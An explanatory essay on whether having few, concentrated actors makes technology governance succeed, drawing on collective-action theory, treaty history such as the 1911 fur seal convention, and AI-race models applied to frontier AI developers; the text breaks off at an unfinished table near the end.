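# The Number and Concentration of Key Actors as a Predictor of Technology Governance Success

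## What the claim says and how actors are counted

Technology governance is the setting and enforcing of rules for how people develop, sell and use a technology. The rules may be treaties, national laws, agreements among companies or professional norms. The rules for one technology and the bodies that monitor them make up a regime. A common explanation for why some regimes have worked and others have not is the number of actors the rules have to bind. On this view, two governments or five companies can strike a bargain that two hundred could not. The usual examples are the two superpowers of the Cold War and the few companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and aerosol gases that thin the ozone layer. Writers on artificial intelligence now use the same argument, because a small group of companies trains the most capable models and even fewer companies handle many of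 the steps in supplying the chips.

The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, having few actors causes success, so effective rules will follow if governance begins while only a handful of firms or states control a technology. In the weak form, having few actors only makes success more likely, other things equal. One clear case of a small group that failed to govern itself is enough to refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to test because there are few dangerous technologies to compare, and they differ in many ways besides the number of people who made them.

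Paul Scharre makes the weak claim about weapons in *Army of None* (2018), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. He calls the number of countries that must take part in a ban a critical factor, and says arms control was easier when there were only two great powers. He also says that limits on the quantity of arms have been exceptionally difficult even among a few parties, which is a reason to drop the strong form of the claim.

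Belfield (2025) makes the clearest version of the claim about AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He argues that international governance can focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies because training the largest models takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. He adds that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, keeps control lists of goods with both civilian and military uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI chain have one to three. This compares some of the most concentrated steps in the AI chain with the full range of the nuclear one, though the gap at those steps is real. On this basis, he proposes an international AI agency, backed by an agreement under which states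 without certified rules for frontier AI could not import advanced chips.

Belfield takes the nuclear regime as his model, as many others do. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things and that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. It therefore matters exactly what is being compared.

### What RAND's comparison measured

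In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with four technologies that others had already proposed as models. He rated each on its security or safety risks, whether it has both civilian and military uses, the barriers to competing in its development, and whether it involves controllable physical assets. The number of actors was not one of his criteria.

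| Technology | High barriers to entry | Controllable physical assets | What happened, in Vermeer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | No use in war since 1945; dozens of states could get the bomb, ten did |
| The Internet | Decreasing over time | Yes | Mostly a success, under private leadership |
| Encryption products | No | No | Controls worked at first, then collapsed |
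| Genetic engineering | No | Yes | A 1970s research pause held; rules on editing human embryos failed in 2018 |

The number of actors does come up in passing. The 1970s pause covered certain experiments with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA spliced together from different organisms, and Vermeer credits its success to shared norms and a shared view of the risks among a "relatively small community" of researchers. When the debate later turned to editing human embryos, the group with a stake in it was larger, which fits the weak claim. But commercial interests had also grown, and the dispute had shifted from laboratory safety to ethics, where agreement is harder to reach. Two cases are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

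Encryption has the same problem. Before the 1970s, the US Department of Defense made encryption products and hardly anyone else wanted them. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and banks and online shops came to need it. The United States largely dismantled its export controls on encryption within a few years of a critical 1996 National Academies report. The number of actors had risen enormously by then, but Vermeer attributes the change to the loss of consensus between government and industry and the difficulty of controlling software, and he may well be right.

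The nuclear row has a different problem. Ten states have built the bomb although dozens could have, and Vermeer considers this a success of the nonproliferation regime. If he is right, the small number of nuclear-armed states is partly a result of governance, and citing today's number as the reason the regime worked gets the causation at least partly backwards.

### Number, concentration, entry barrier and level

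The phrase "few actors" tends to cover four separate things. The number of actors is a simple count. Concentration is the share of production or capability that the largest few hold, whatever the total number. An entry barrier is anything that keeps newcomers out, such as cost, know-how, materials or law. The level is the kind of actor one chooses to count: firms, states, users, or suppliers of some input.

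Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. A monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000, the maximum. If *n* firms have equal shares, each holds 100/*n* per cent and the index is 10,000/*n*, so dividing 10,000 by the index gives *n*. When shares are unequal, the same division gives the effective number of actors, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration.

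Suppose one firm has 60% of a market and eight others have 5% each. The large firm contributes 60² = 3,600 to the index and the small ones contribute 8 × 5² = 200, for a total of 3,800. The effective number of firms is therefore 10,000/3,800, or about 2.6, although the market has nine. By this measure the market is more concentrated than one with five equal firms, which has an index of 2,000.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index squares each firm's market share, so large shares dominate the result, which can mislead when the index is used for governance. If one firm holds 60% of a market and eight others hold 5% each, the index is 3,800. If 800 firms split the same 40% equally, each holds 0.05%, their squared shares add up to 2, and the index falls only to 3,602. The effective number of firms rises only from 2.6 to 2.8, but the number of firms to inspect rises from nine to 801.

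The effective number also does not show whose consent a rule needs. A key actor is a firm or state whose refusal alone would defeat or badly weaken the rule. If a rule works as long as it covers 90% of output, the giant is the only key actor in the nine-firm market, because any one of the small firms can stay out without much harm. If a single careless producer can cause a disaster for everyone, all nine are key actors. The right count depends on how the harm comes about, which cannot be determined from market shares.

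A concentration index also describes an industry at one moment, and entry barriers largely decide how long that concentration lasts, so two industries with the same index today may be very different to govern in five years. When incumbents hold back, they leave unmet demand, and if barriers are low, new entrants will meet it. Belfield's case, for example, assumes that better models will keep requiring much more computing power. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if that trend failed, if developers found it hard to gather enough electricity in one place, or if better algorithms or training spread across many sites removed the need for giant data centres.

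Writers most often talk past one another about the level at which they count actors. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists potential key actors that include AI companies, suppliers of computing hardware, states, standards bodies and international organisations, and the count differs for each kind. Belfield's 5 to 10 actors are companies and his one to three are suppliers, whereas a treaty binds states. If most of the companies are in one country, its government can in principle reach them all with one law, so a dozen firms can be counted as one key actor. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks for US support of international tools to slow AI development deliberately. It describes pressure at two levels, on each company and on each country, not to slow down alone.

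In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposes a plan that involves a different number of actors at each step. First, one company admits outside evaluators to its offices, which Anthropic has committed to do without waiting for others. Next, the leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though some forms of this coordination would need government support. Last, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Success at one step would be weak evidence that the next would succeed.

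Users form a separate level of actors. Gibbons points out that the harm from AI arises downstream, when individuals use released models maliciously at scale. If a technology has five makers and a vast number of possible misusers, the small number of makers helps only with rules that they can carry out on everyone's behalf, such as building in safeguards before release.

Even at a single level, the count depends on how capable an actor must be to be included. Two months after his first essay, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". That need not contradict Belfield's count of 5 to 10, since fewer companies can train the largest models than can build AI powerful enough to worry about. Anyone citing a number should say which group it covers.

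### Three meanings of success

"Success" also needs a careful definition. A regime may succeed by being signed, by being obeyed, or by changing the outcome it was meant to change. Regimes often succeed in one of these ways but not another. States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but it has never come into force. US export controls on encryption were law for two decades and very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption, but, as Vermeer reports, the motivated users who probably worried the security agencies most got it anyway.

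States can also show restraint without much help from an agreement. Scharre observes that they have routinely broken binding treaties and have sometimes held back with no formal agreement. In the Second World War, Germany and Japan did not use poison gas against enemies who could retaliate in kind. Japan did use it against China, which had none, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers. Fear of retaliation explains this pattern better than treaty commitments do.

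Vermeer defines governance failure as a broadly adverse outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. This definition works for his cases, but it leaves out two kinds of failure that matter here. Actors may fail to agree on a regime, or they may all obey one that has no effect. The second is a real danger for agreements among a few actors. In the nine-firm market, the largest firm might be the only one to sign and might comply fully, but total output might hardly change because the other eight expand to take over its customers.

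### Why restraint is hard, and how numbers could help

Much of what governance is meant to provide is a public good, meaning that no one can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. An intact ozone layer protects even countries that did not pay to replace CFCs. This invites free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any.

The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma. In a version with two AI developers, each must choose whether to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. Using invented scores, each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing scores 4 rather than 3 if the rival slows, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races, so each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, when both could have had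 3. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the model to the industry: AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but a company or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat.

The model has two players, the smallest number that can have the problem at all. Fewness by itself does not solve it.

Much depends on whether the scores are right. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. In the dilemma above, even full confidence would not be enough, because a developer that is sure of its rival's restraint does best by racing. But if racing alone were also dangerous for the racer, and scored 2 instead of 4, a developer that expected its rival to slow down would prefer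 to slow down too, because that would score 3. One that expected a race would still prefer to race. Confidence in the rival's restraint would then be enough to make restraint rational, so anything that made a rival easier to observe would be very valuable.

In other cases, the parties face neither kind of dilemma. In a 2007 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. He argued that the United States would have gained from complying with Montreal even if no other country had, and would have lost from complying with Kyoto even if every other country had. For a state in either position, the number of other parties does not affect the decision.

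Where the number of actors does affect governance, it could do so in four ways. The first is through incentives. An actor that makes up a large part of the group receives a large part of the benefit of its own restraint, which is roughly why the economist Mancur Olson expected small groups to provide public goods more readily than large ones. The second is through enforcement, since somebody has to take on the work of punishing a lone defector, and in a large group each member can leave that to the rest. Third, monitoring should get easier with fewer factories, arsenals or data centres to watch, and Scharre thinks mutual restraint depends on countries knowing whether the others comply. Fourth, having few actors can make governance harder, because a few rich companies can organise against a rule, or write it themselves, more easily than a thousand small ones. Karpf (2026) raises this kind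 of concern about Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that the race is dangerous, but he thinks the danger comes from "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" competing for customers and investors, and he asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

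## How the number of actors changes the incentive to cooperate

The expectation that small groups cooperate more easily goes back largely to *The Logic of Collective Action*, in which Olson (1965) argued against the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. For example, the members of a cartel all want a high price, but each would rather get it without cutting its own output. Olson concluded that self-interested members will not pursue their common goal unless the group is quite small, or someone forces them or rewards them separately for taking part.

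His argument starts with one member deciding whether to pay for a collective good alone. Suppose the good is worth 100 to the whole group and costs 20. In a group of four equal members, each receives a benefit of 25, so any one of them would gain by paying the full 20. In a group of ten, each receives 10, so nobody will pay alone. A member gains by paying alone if its share of the group's total benefit exceeds the cost divided by that total, which here is 20/100.

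Even a member that gains from paying for a collective good alone will buy less of it than would be best for the group. A member that receives a quarter of the benefit stops buying once one more unit costs a quarter of what it is worth to the group. The others already enjoy what that member has bought, so they add nothing. Olson called this a tendency for the small to "exploit" the great.

The number of members matters here only because it limits how large their shares can be. If one of the ten members receives 30% of the benefit, it gets 30 at a cost of 20, so it will pay. The argument therefore depends on the largest member's share, which is closer to a measure of concentration than to the number of members.

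When no member will contribute alone, the members have to find one another, bargain over who contributes what, and run some kind of organisation. This takes more resources in total as the group grows, although it may take fewer per member. In larger groups, then, each member gains less, a few members are less likely to find it worthwhile to act for everyone, and getting started takes more resources.

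Olson sorted groups into three types. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to provide some of the good alone. In a latent group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and the group gets nothing without coercion or separate rewards. An intermediate group falls between these: no member will provide any of the good alone, but the others notice when one stops contributing and may then stop too. A member who foresees this may or may not keep contributing, so Olson considered the outcome indeterminate.

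Two superpowers or five AI companies form an intermediate group if each would lose by holding back alone. The book most often cited for the advantage of small numbers makes no firm prediction about such groups, which are the ones that matter most here. It gives stronger reasons to expect very large groups to fail than to expect small ones to succeed.

### The smallest group that gains

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) extended the prisoner's dilemma to many players and asked how many must cooperate before the cooperators are better off than if nobody had. He called this number *k*. A group of *k* cooperators gains from its own restraint even if everyone else free-rides, although the free-riders gain more.

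A simple game shows where *k* comes from. Each of *n* members has one unit to keep or contribute to a common good. Each unit contributed returns *a* to every member, including the contributor. If *a* is less than 1 but *na* is more than 1, nobody gains by contributing alone, but everyone gains if all contribute. When *m* members contribute, each of them gives up 1 and receives *ma*, so *k*, the size of the smallest group that gains, is the smallest whole number above 1/*a*. With *a* = 0.15, *k* is 7, because seven contributors each give up 1 and receive 1.05, while the other members receive 1.05 without contributing.

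Schelling warned that knowing *k* alone may not be enough. Whalers who want a lighthouse need only enough members to keep each one's share of the cost small. If they want to conserve whales, success depends on how many ships stay outside the agreement, because no group that limits its catch can gain, however large, if outsiders hunt enough. Rules for a technology are more like whale conservation than like the lighthouse if outsiders can expand to do what members give up.

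### When the same actors meet repeatedly

Members of small groups often deal with one another repeatedly, an advantage that a model of a one-off choice leaves out. How much this helps depends on how much they care about later rounds. The discount factor, *d*, measures this as the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and is low for actors that are impatient or think the game may soon end.

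The standard calculation assumes perfect monitoring, so everyone sees a defection at once, and permanent retaliation, so nobody cooperates again after one defection. In the earlier example with two AI developers, a developer that broke a mutual slowdown would get 4 instead of 3 in that round, then 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today, which is at least as much as the gain of 1 if *d* is at least 1/3.

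Suppose *n* equal firms in a price cartel share a total profit of 1 in each round. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost the whole profit once and gets nothing afterwards. Staying in the cartel is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the value a firm places today on one unit of profit in the next round. A firm therefore does at least as well by staying if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This minimum is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten.

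The public good works differently. When all *n* members contribute, each gains *na* − 1 per round. A defector keeps its unit and collects (*n* − 1)*a* from the others' contributions, once. Contributing pays if (*na* − 1)/(1 − *d*) is at least (*n* − 1)*a*, which rearranges to:

*d* ≥ (1 − *a*)/((*n* − 1)*a*)

The effect of group size depends on how *a*, each member's return on a contribution, changes as the group grows. If the total return, *r* = *na*, stays the same, more members share the same benefit. If *a* stays the same, newcomers benefit without taking anything from the rest.

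| Members | Lowest *d* for a price cartel | Lowest *d* for a public good, total return fixed at 1.5 | Lowest *d* for a public good, return per member fixed at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.003 |

The two public goods are identical for a group of two, but adding members affects cooperation in opposite ways. With a fixed total return, cooperation gets harder as the group grows, though most of the increase comes early and the threshold never exceeds 1/*r*, or 0.67. With a fixed return per member, it gets easier, because a defector loses the contributions of more partners. When the total return is fixed, the k-group grows from 2 members in a group of 2 to 7 in a group of 10 and 67 in a group of 100. It stays at 2 if the return per member is fixed at 0.75.

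A patient group can still fail to cooperate. Universal defection is also stable at every value of *d*, since no member gains by being the only one to cooperate. A group that meets the threshold can sustain a bargain, but its members still have to reach one.

### The objections to Olson

A long dispute over Olson's conclusion centres on the difference between the two public goods. Olson claimed that larger groups fall further short of the ideal amount of a collective good and also provide less of it in total. In *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, Chamberlin (1974) showed that the second claim is not generally true. For goods that newcomers can enjoy without leaving less for others, the total rises with group size, because a member usually cuts its own contribution by less than the others have added. For goods that members must divide, such as the sales available at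 a cartel's high price, crowding dominates and the total falls.

The political scientist Russell Hardin raised a related objection in his 1982 book *Collective Action*, and the sociologists Oliver and Marwell extended it in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988). Their central idea is jointness of supply. A good has pure jointness if it costs the same however many people use it, as a bridge does, and no jointness if its cost rises in proportion to the number of users.

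They illustrated the case without jointness with computer terminals that every member of a university department may use. A department of ten needs five terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. A $500 terminal improves its buyer's own access by a tenth of the total in the small department and by a hundredth in the large one. To justify the purchase, the buyer would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and more than $50,000 in the large one, so Olson's argument is correct in this case.

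Now suppose the department wants a connection to an outside network for a fixed fee, and one person in 100 has both the interest and the money to pay it. The chance that a department contains at least one such person is about 10% with ten members, about 60% with 100, and close to 100% with 1,000. Oliver and Marwell also found that a larger group may need fewer contributors when its members differ. In their example, a software package cost $125 and members were willing to pay $5 on average. A group of 100 needed 20 contributors, while a group of 10,000 needed 16 because it had more unusually generous members.

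These objections are right about many collective goods, but they are weaker against the claim about technology governance, because people who make that claim usually imagine the same industry or world divided among fewer or more actors. Suppose a world government could gain 1.5 units of benefit for every unit it gave up through restraint. If that world is divided into *n* equal states, each state bears the full loss from its own restraint but receives only 1/*n* of the benefit. This is the public good with a fixed total return, and Olson is right that the incentive to cooperate weakens as the number of actors grows.

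The objections do apply to people who benefit from a rule without having to restrain themselves. Oliver and Marwell note that the cost of cleaning up pollution grows with the number of polluters, but the cost of campaigning for a law that makes them clean it up does not. A large public that wants AI companies regulated may therefore be an advantage, even though a large number of AI companies is not.

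### Why states find it harder to retaliate in large groups

With a fixed total return, moving from 10 members to 100 raises the lowest workable *d* only from 0.63 to 0.66. If large groups do much worse than that in practice, it is probably because perfect monitoring and universal retaliation become less realistic as numbers grow. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) explained why, identifying three ways in which larger numbers hinder cooperation between states.

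As the number of actors grows, it becomes harder to find a common interest and negotiate over it. Oye contrasted the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to find a way out, with the crisis of 1914, in which many had to work out one another's interests at the same time. Adding states also makes it more likely that at least one is impatient, poorly informed or unable to control its own officials. If each state independently has a 5% chance of being unreliable, the chance that all of them are reliable is 90% for two states, 60% for ten and 36% for 20.

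His third point is that punishment is harder to target in a larger group. When there are only two states, one can answer a broken promise in kind and hurt only the state that broke it. In a group of 20, a state that retaliates by abandoning its own restraint also hurts the 18 that kept their word, and they may retaliate in turn. The threat of permanent retaliation, on which the calculations depend, is then either not credible or very destructive. States can avoid this with a penalty that falls only on the violator, such as a trade restriction, but somebody has to agree on it and carry it out.

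However, cooperation need not decline steadily as groups grow. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) modelled repeated contributions by members who are sometimes unable to contribute. For some parameter values, adding members strengthened the incentive to cooperate in small groups and weakened it in large ones. In a large group, enough other members can probably provide the good even if one defects, so a defection is less likely to trigger punishment. Under this model, a group of two or three could be too small, contrary to a simple rule that fewer is better.

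The effect of the number of actors also depends on what other dealings states have with each other. Axelrod and Keohane (1985) argued in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* that the success of reciprocity depends on links between issues and on the institutions in which states negotiate. Two governments that trade and share a border have more ways to reward and punish each other than two whose only dealings are over one weapon.

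### Treaties that enforce themselves

The repeated game assumes that every member starts inside the agreement. In practice, states can decline to join, and no world government can make them. The economist Scott Barrett modeled this choice in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), looking for treaties that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little better than no cooperation. They can attract many members only when countries would gain little by moving from no cooperation to full cooperation.

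The public-good game above shows how this can happen. Suppose a treaty's members act in their joint interest, so they contribute if at least *k* have joined and otherwise do nothing. A treaty with exactly *k* members is stable, because if one leaves, the rest stop contributing and the leaver loses its gain. Any larger treaty is unstable, because a member can leave while the others keep contributing. The more valuable cooperation is, the smaller *k* becomes, and so the smaller the stable treaty.

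With ten countries and *a* = 0.15, full cooperation would produce a total gain of 5, and the stable treaty has seven members and produces 3.5. If *a* rises to 0.6, full cooperation would produce 50, but the stable treaty produces only 10 because it has just two members, which is enough to make contributing worthwhile. The treaty's share of the possible gain falls from 70% to 20%. When each country's restraint is very valuable to the others, a few will restrain themselves whatever the rest do, and the rest, knowing this, stay out.

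Trade measures can change this. Barrett (1999) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a ban on trade with non-members can make joining attractive once enough others have joined. In the example with *a* = 0.6, a country that joins loses 0.4 after counting its own benefit from its contribution. Suppose that an outsider loses 0.1 for each member that refuses to trade with it, and that members lose nothing by refusing. An outsider facing three members loses 0.3 and stays out, but one facing five would lose 0.5, so it joins, and then so does everyone else. There are now two stable outcomes, a treaty with very few members and a universal one, and negotiators need to get enough countries to join to pass the tipping point.

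The assumption that a trade ban costs members nothing is a strong one. If cutting off an outsider also hurts the members, they may not do it, and an outsider that expects this will ignore the threat. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

Barrett (1999) concluded that side payments to reluctant countries have almost no effect by themselves on what a treaty can sustain when its members must enforce it themselves. In the earlier example, the two members would each gain 0.6 if a third country joined, so they could easily pay it the 0.4 it needs. But each of the two would do better still by leaving and letting others pay. Side payments may bring in poor countries, but then the problem is to keep the rich ones paying.

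### Four states and the fur seals

Payments and a trade ban did work together in the North Pacific. Most of the region's fur seals breed on Alaska's Pribilof Islands, but they spend much of the year in the open ocean, where ships of any nation could hunt them. The naturalist Henry Wood Elliott estimated the Pribilof herd at about four million in 1872, according to *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by the US ocean agency NOAA. Hunting at sea then devastated the herd.

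The United States first tried to claim control of the waters. An international tribunal rejected the claim in 1893 and wrote its own rules to protect the seals, but *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* recounts that these failed and hunting at sea increased. In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia signed a treaty. Great Britain, which acted for Canada, was also a key actor because the treaty could take effect only if it joined. Britain refused, and the treaty failed, according to the University of Oregon's treaty database entry, *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*.

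In 1911, with the herd close to collapse, all four governments reached an agreement. The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* banned the killing, capture or pursuit of fur seals at sea. In return, the United States promised Canada and Japan, whose ships would have to stop hunting, 15% each of the skins from its yearly harvest on land. The parties also barred imports of skins taken at sea, which left hunters from other countries with fewer places to sell them. The herd recovered, and the treaty lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941.

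The same four states had failed in 1897, so their number cannot explain why they later succeeded. The terms of the bargain and the state of the herd are more likely explanations. It is still plausible, as is usually argued, that a larger group would have failed, since four governments can divide a harvest and check the division, and each knows that its own departure would probably end the arrangement.

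The payments also avoided the weakness that Barrett describes. The United States paid every year out of a harvest that depended on the treaty. If it stopped paying, Canadian and Japanese ships could go back to sea and destroy the source of its income. Such a link would be harder to build into an agreement where one state's restraint produces nothing it can share with the others.

### Small agreements and the states outside them

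Minilateralism means negotiating among the smallest group of states that can make a real difference, instead of seeking a treaty open to all. The theory gives it some support, because a small group can bargain faster, watch its members more closely and retaliate more precisely. If the group has at least *k* members, they can gain from cooperating before any other state joins.

According to Oye, reducing the number of participants makes cooperation more likely and more robust, but usually makes the gains smaller, just as free trade within a region yields less than free trade across the world. It also tends to harm outsiders, who may respond by trying to undermine the group or enlarge it. In the 1930s, for example, countries formed exclusive trading zones. As Britain lost markets, it turned to preferential trade with its empire and tried to weaken other countries' agreements, while the United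 States sought new trade deals of its own.

Legitimacy is a practical problem as well as a moral one. States that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to think it serves them, and they may see a safety agreement among leading producers as a way to protect those producers' lead. This matters mainly if the excluded states will one day be able to produce the technology. Leaving them out can make the first agreement easier to reach but a later one harder, because they would be asked to accept terms that others wrote. The founders could reduce this problem by publishing the conditions for joining and offering newcomers the same benefits, though they would give up some of the advantage of small numbers.

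A small group cannot solve some problems on its own. Two countries can lower tariffs on each other's goods whatever others do, but two suppliers cannot keep a technology from a third country if another supplier is willing to sell it. Oye used strategic embargoes as his example of such a problem. Belfield's proposal to deny advanced chips to states without certified AI rules is an embargo of this kind. It could begin without most governments, but it would need every government that controls a supplier able to replace the denied chips.

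## How a single defector can undo the restraint of the rest

An embargo fails if one capable supplier keeps selling, but a small country that keeps burning coal hardly changes the climate. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) sorted global public goods by whose efforts determine the result. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries, because their greenhouse gases mix in the same atmosphere. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, because the virus can spread again from a single country that fails to eliminate it. Mutual restraint means agreeing not to do something, such as using nuclear weapons, that one state can do regardless of what the others decide.

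In a total-effort problem such as cutting emissions, a defector removes only its own contribution, so what the largest emitters do matters more than how many countries there are. In a weakest-link problem, every country is a key actor, and each additional country is one more that might fail. The same is true of mutual restraint when a single breach is enough to do the damage. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology that other suppliers were withholding. Similarly, once one company has released an open-weight AI model, its rivals cannot undo the release by withholding their own models.

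Some agreements to hold back are total-effort problems, in which harm builds up gradually and one small violator does little damage, as when many factories each release a little of a harmful gas. Weakest-link and restraint problems also call for different remedies. A country that fails to vaccinate its children may lack money or control of its territory, so other countries can protect themselves by helping it. Breaking a promise of restraint is usually a choice, so the other countries have to change the violator's incentives or deny it the means.

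### The chance that at least one actor proceeds

Suppose each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of breaking the restraint. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one proceeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of defecting, the chance that at least one defects is about 19% for 4 actors, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100. For 20 actors to be as safe as 4, each one's chance of defecting would have to fall to about 1%. Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding actors. If 5% is each actor's annual chance, the chance that at least one of 4 actors defects within five years is also about 64%.

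An average value of *p* can hide the one actor that creates most of the risk. Suppose 19 actors each have a 1% chance of proceeding and one has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one proceeds is 59%. Removing ten of the careful actors lowers it only to 54%, while removing the reckless one lowers it to 17%.

The formula also assumes that actors decide independently, but real actors read the same news and respond to the same crises. Suppose a crisis has a 10% chance of occurring, each actor has a 50% chance of proceeding if it does, and nobody proceeds otherwise. Each actor's overall probability is still 5%, but the chance that at least one proceeds is now about 9% for four actors and 10% for 20 or 100. Going from four actors to 100 hardly changes that chance, although far more of them proceed together when the crisis comes. If some actors instead proceed because others hold back, for example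 to take over an abandoned market, the chance that at least one proceeds can exceed what the formula gives.

War was a shared shock of this kind for nuclear physicists. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project.

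### Why well-meaning actors still go wrong

Rotblat was trying to do the right thing, and Bostrom and colleagues showed that good intentions do not remove the problem. In their model, any one of several actors can take a step that would affect everyone, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the step's true value, *V*, so each actor estimates it with a random error and proceeds if the estimate is positive.

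Suppose *V* is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step beneficial. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. Although no actor is selfish or biased, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. As the group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate, but its highest estimate tends to become more exaggerated. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the prize the most.

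Many people could have introduced European rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who released them in 1859 thinking a few could do little harm. AI developers could make the same kind of mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

The curse also works in reverse when any single actor can block a good step, as Britain did with the fur seal treaty of 1897. The table applies the same assumptions to five actors under four decision rules.

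| Who decides | Chance of taking a harmful step (*V* = −1) | Chance of taking a beneficial step (*V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor may proceed | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One actor chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors become just reluctant enough to act alone to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Two of the three methods they describe are sharing information and correcting for the curse privately. Actors can share their evidence and reasoning, although disagreement often survives discussion, and sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous to share. They can also correct privately by asking what the step is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, four actors who each want the best result for the group should proceed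 only if their estimates exceed 1, instead of 0. That cuts the chance of taking the harmful step from about 50% to 9%, and they still take the beneficial step 94% of the time.

The remaining remedy is for an actor to defer to the group when acting, even if it still disagrees. It can follow existing laws, accept a majority vote or, if no vote is possible, imagine how one would go. But if only those able to take the step can vote, the result will be biased toward taking it. The vote would exclude everyone who could have developed the ability but chose not to because they thought the step was a bad idea. A vote among the leading AI companies would have this bias.

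All these remedies depend on actors that care about the common good. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that professional or industry norms are not enough when the private rewards of a harmful action outweigh the disapproval it brings, and they expect this to be true of AI.

### Races to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled actors with a strong private reward. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

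In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is high, a team gains little by dropping precautions. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

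If teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, so it has less to lose by cutting them, and safety falls.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader looks at its lead over the second team and chooses a safety level equal to that lead divided by *e*, up to full safety. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses *s* = 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Adding teams tends to shrink the lead. The formulas give these chances of disaster at *e* = 1:

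| What each team knows | *µ* = 2, two teams | *µ* = 2, five teams | *µ* = 10, two teams | *µ* = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
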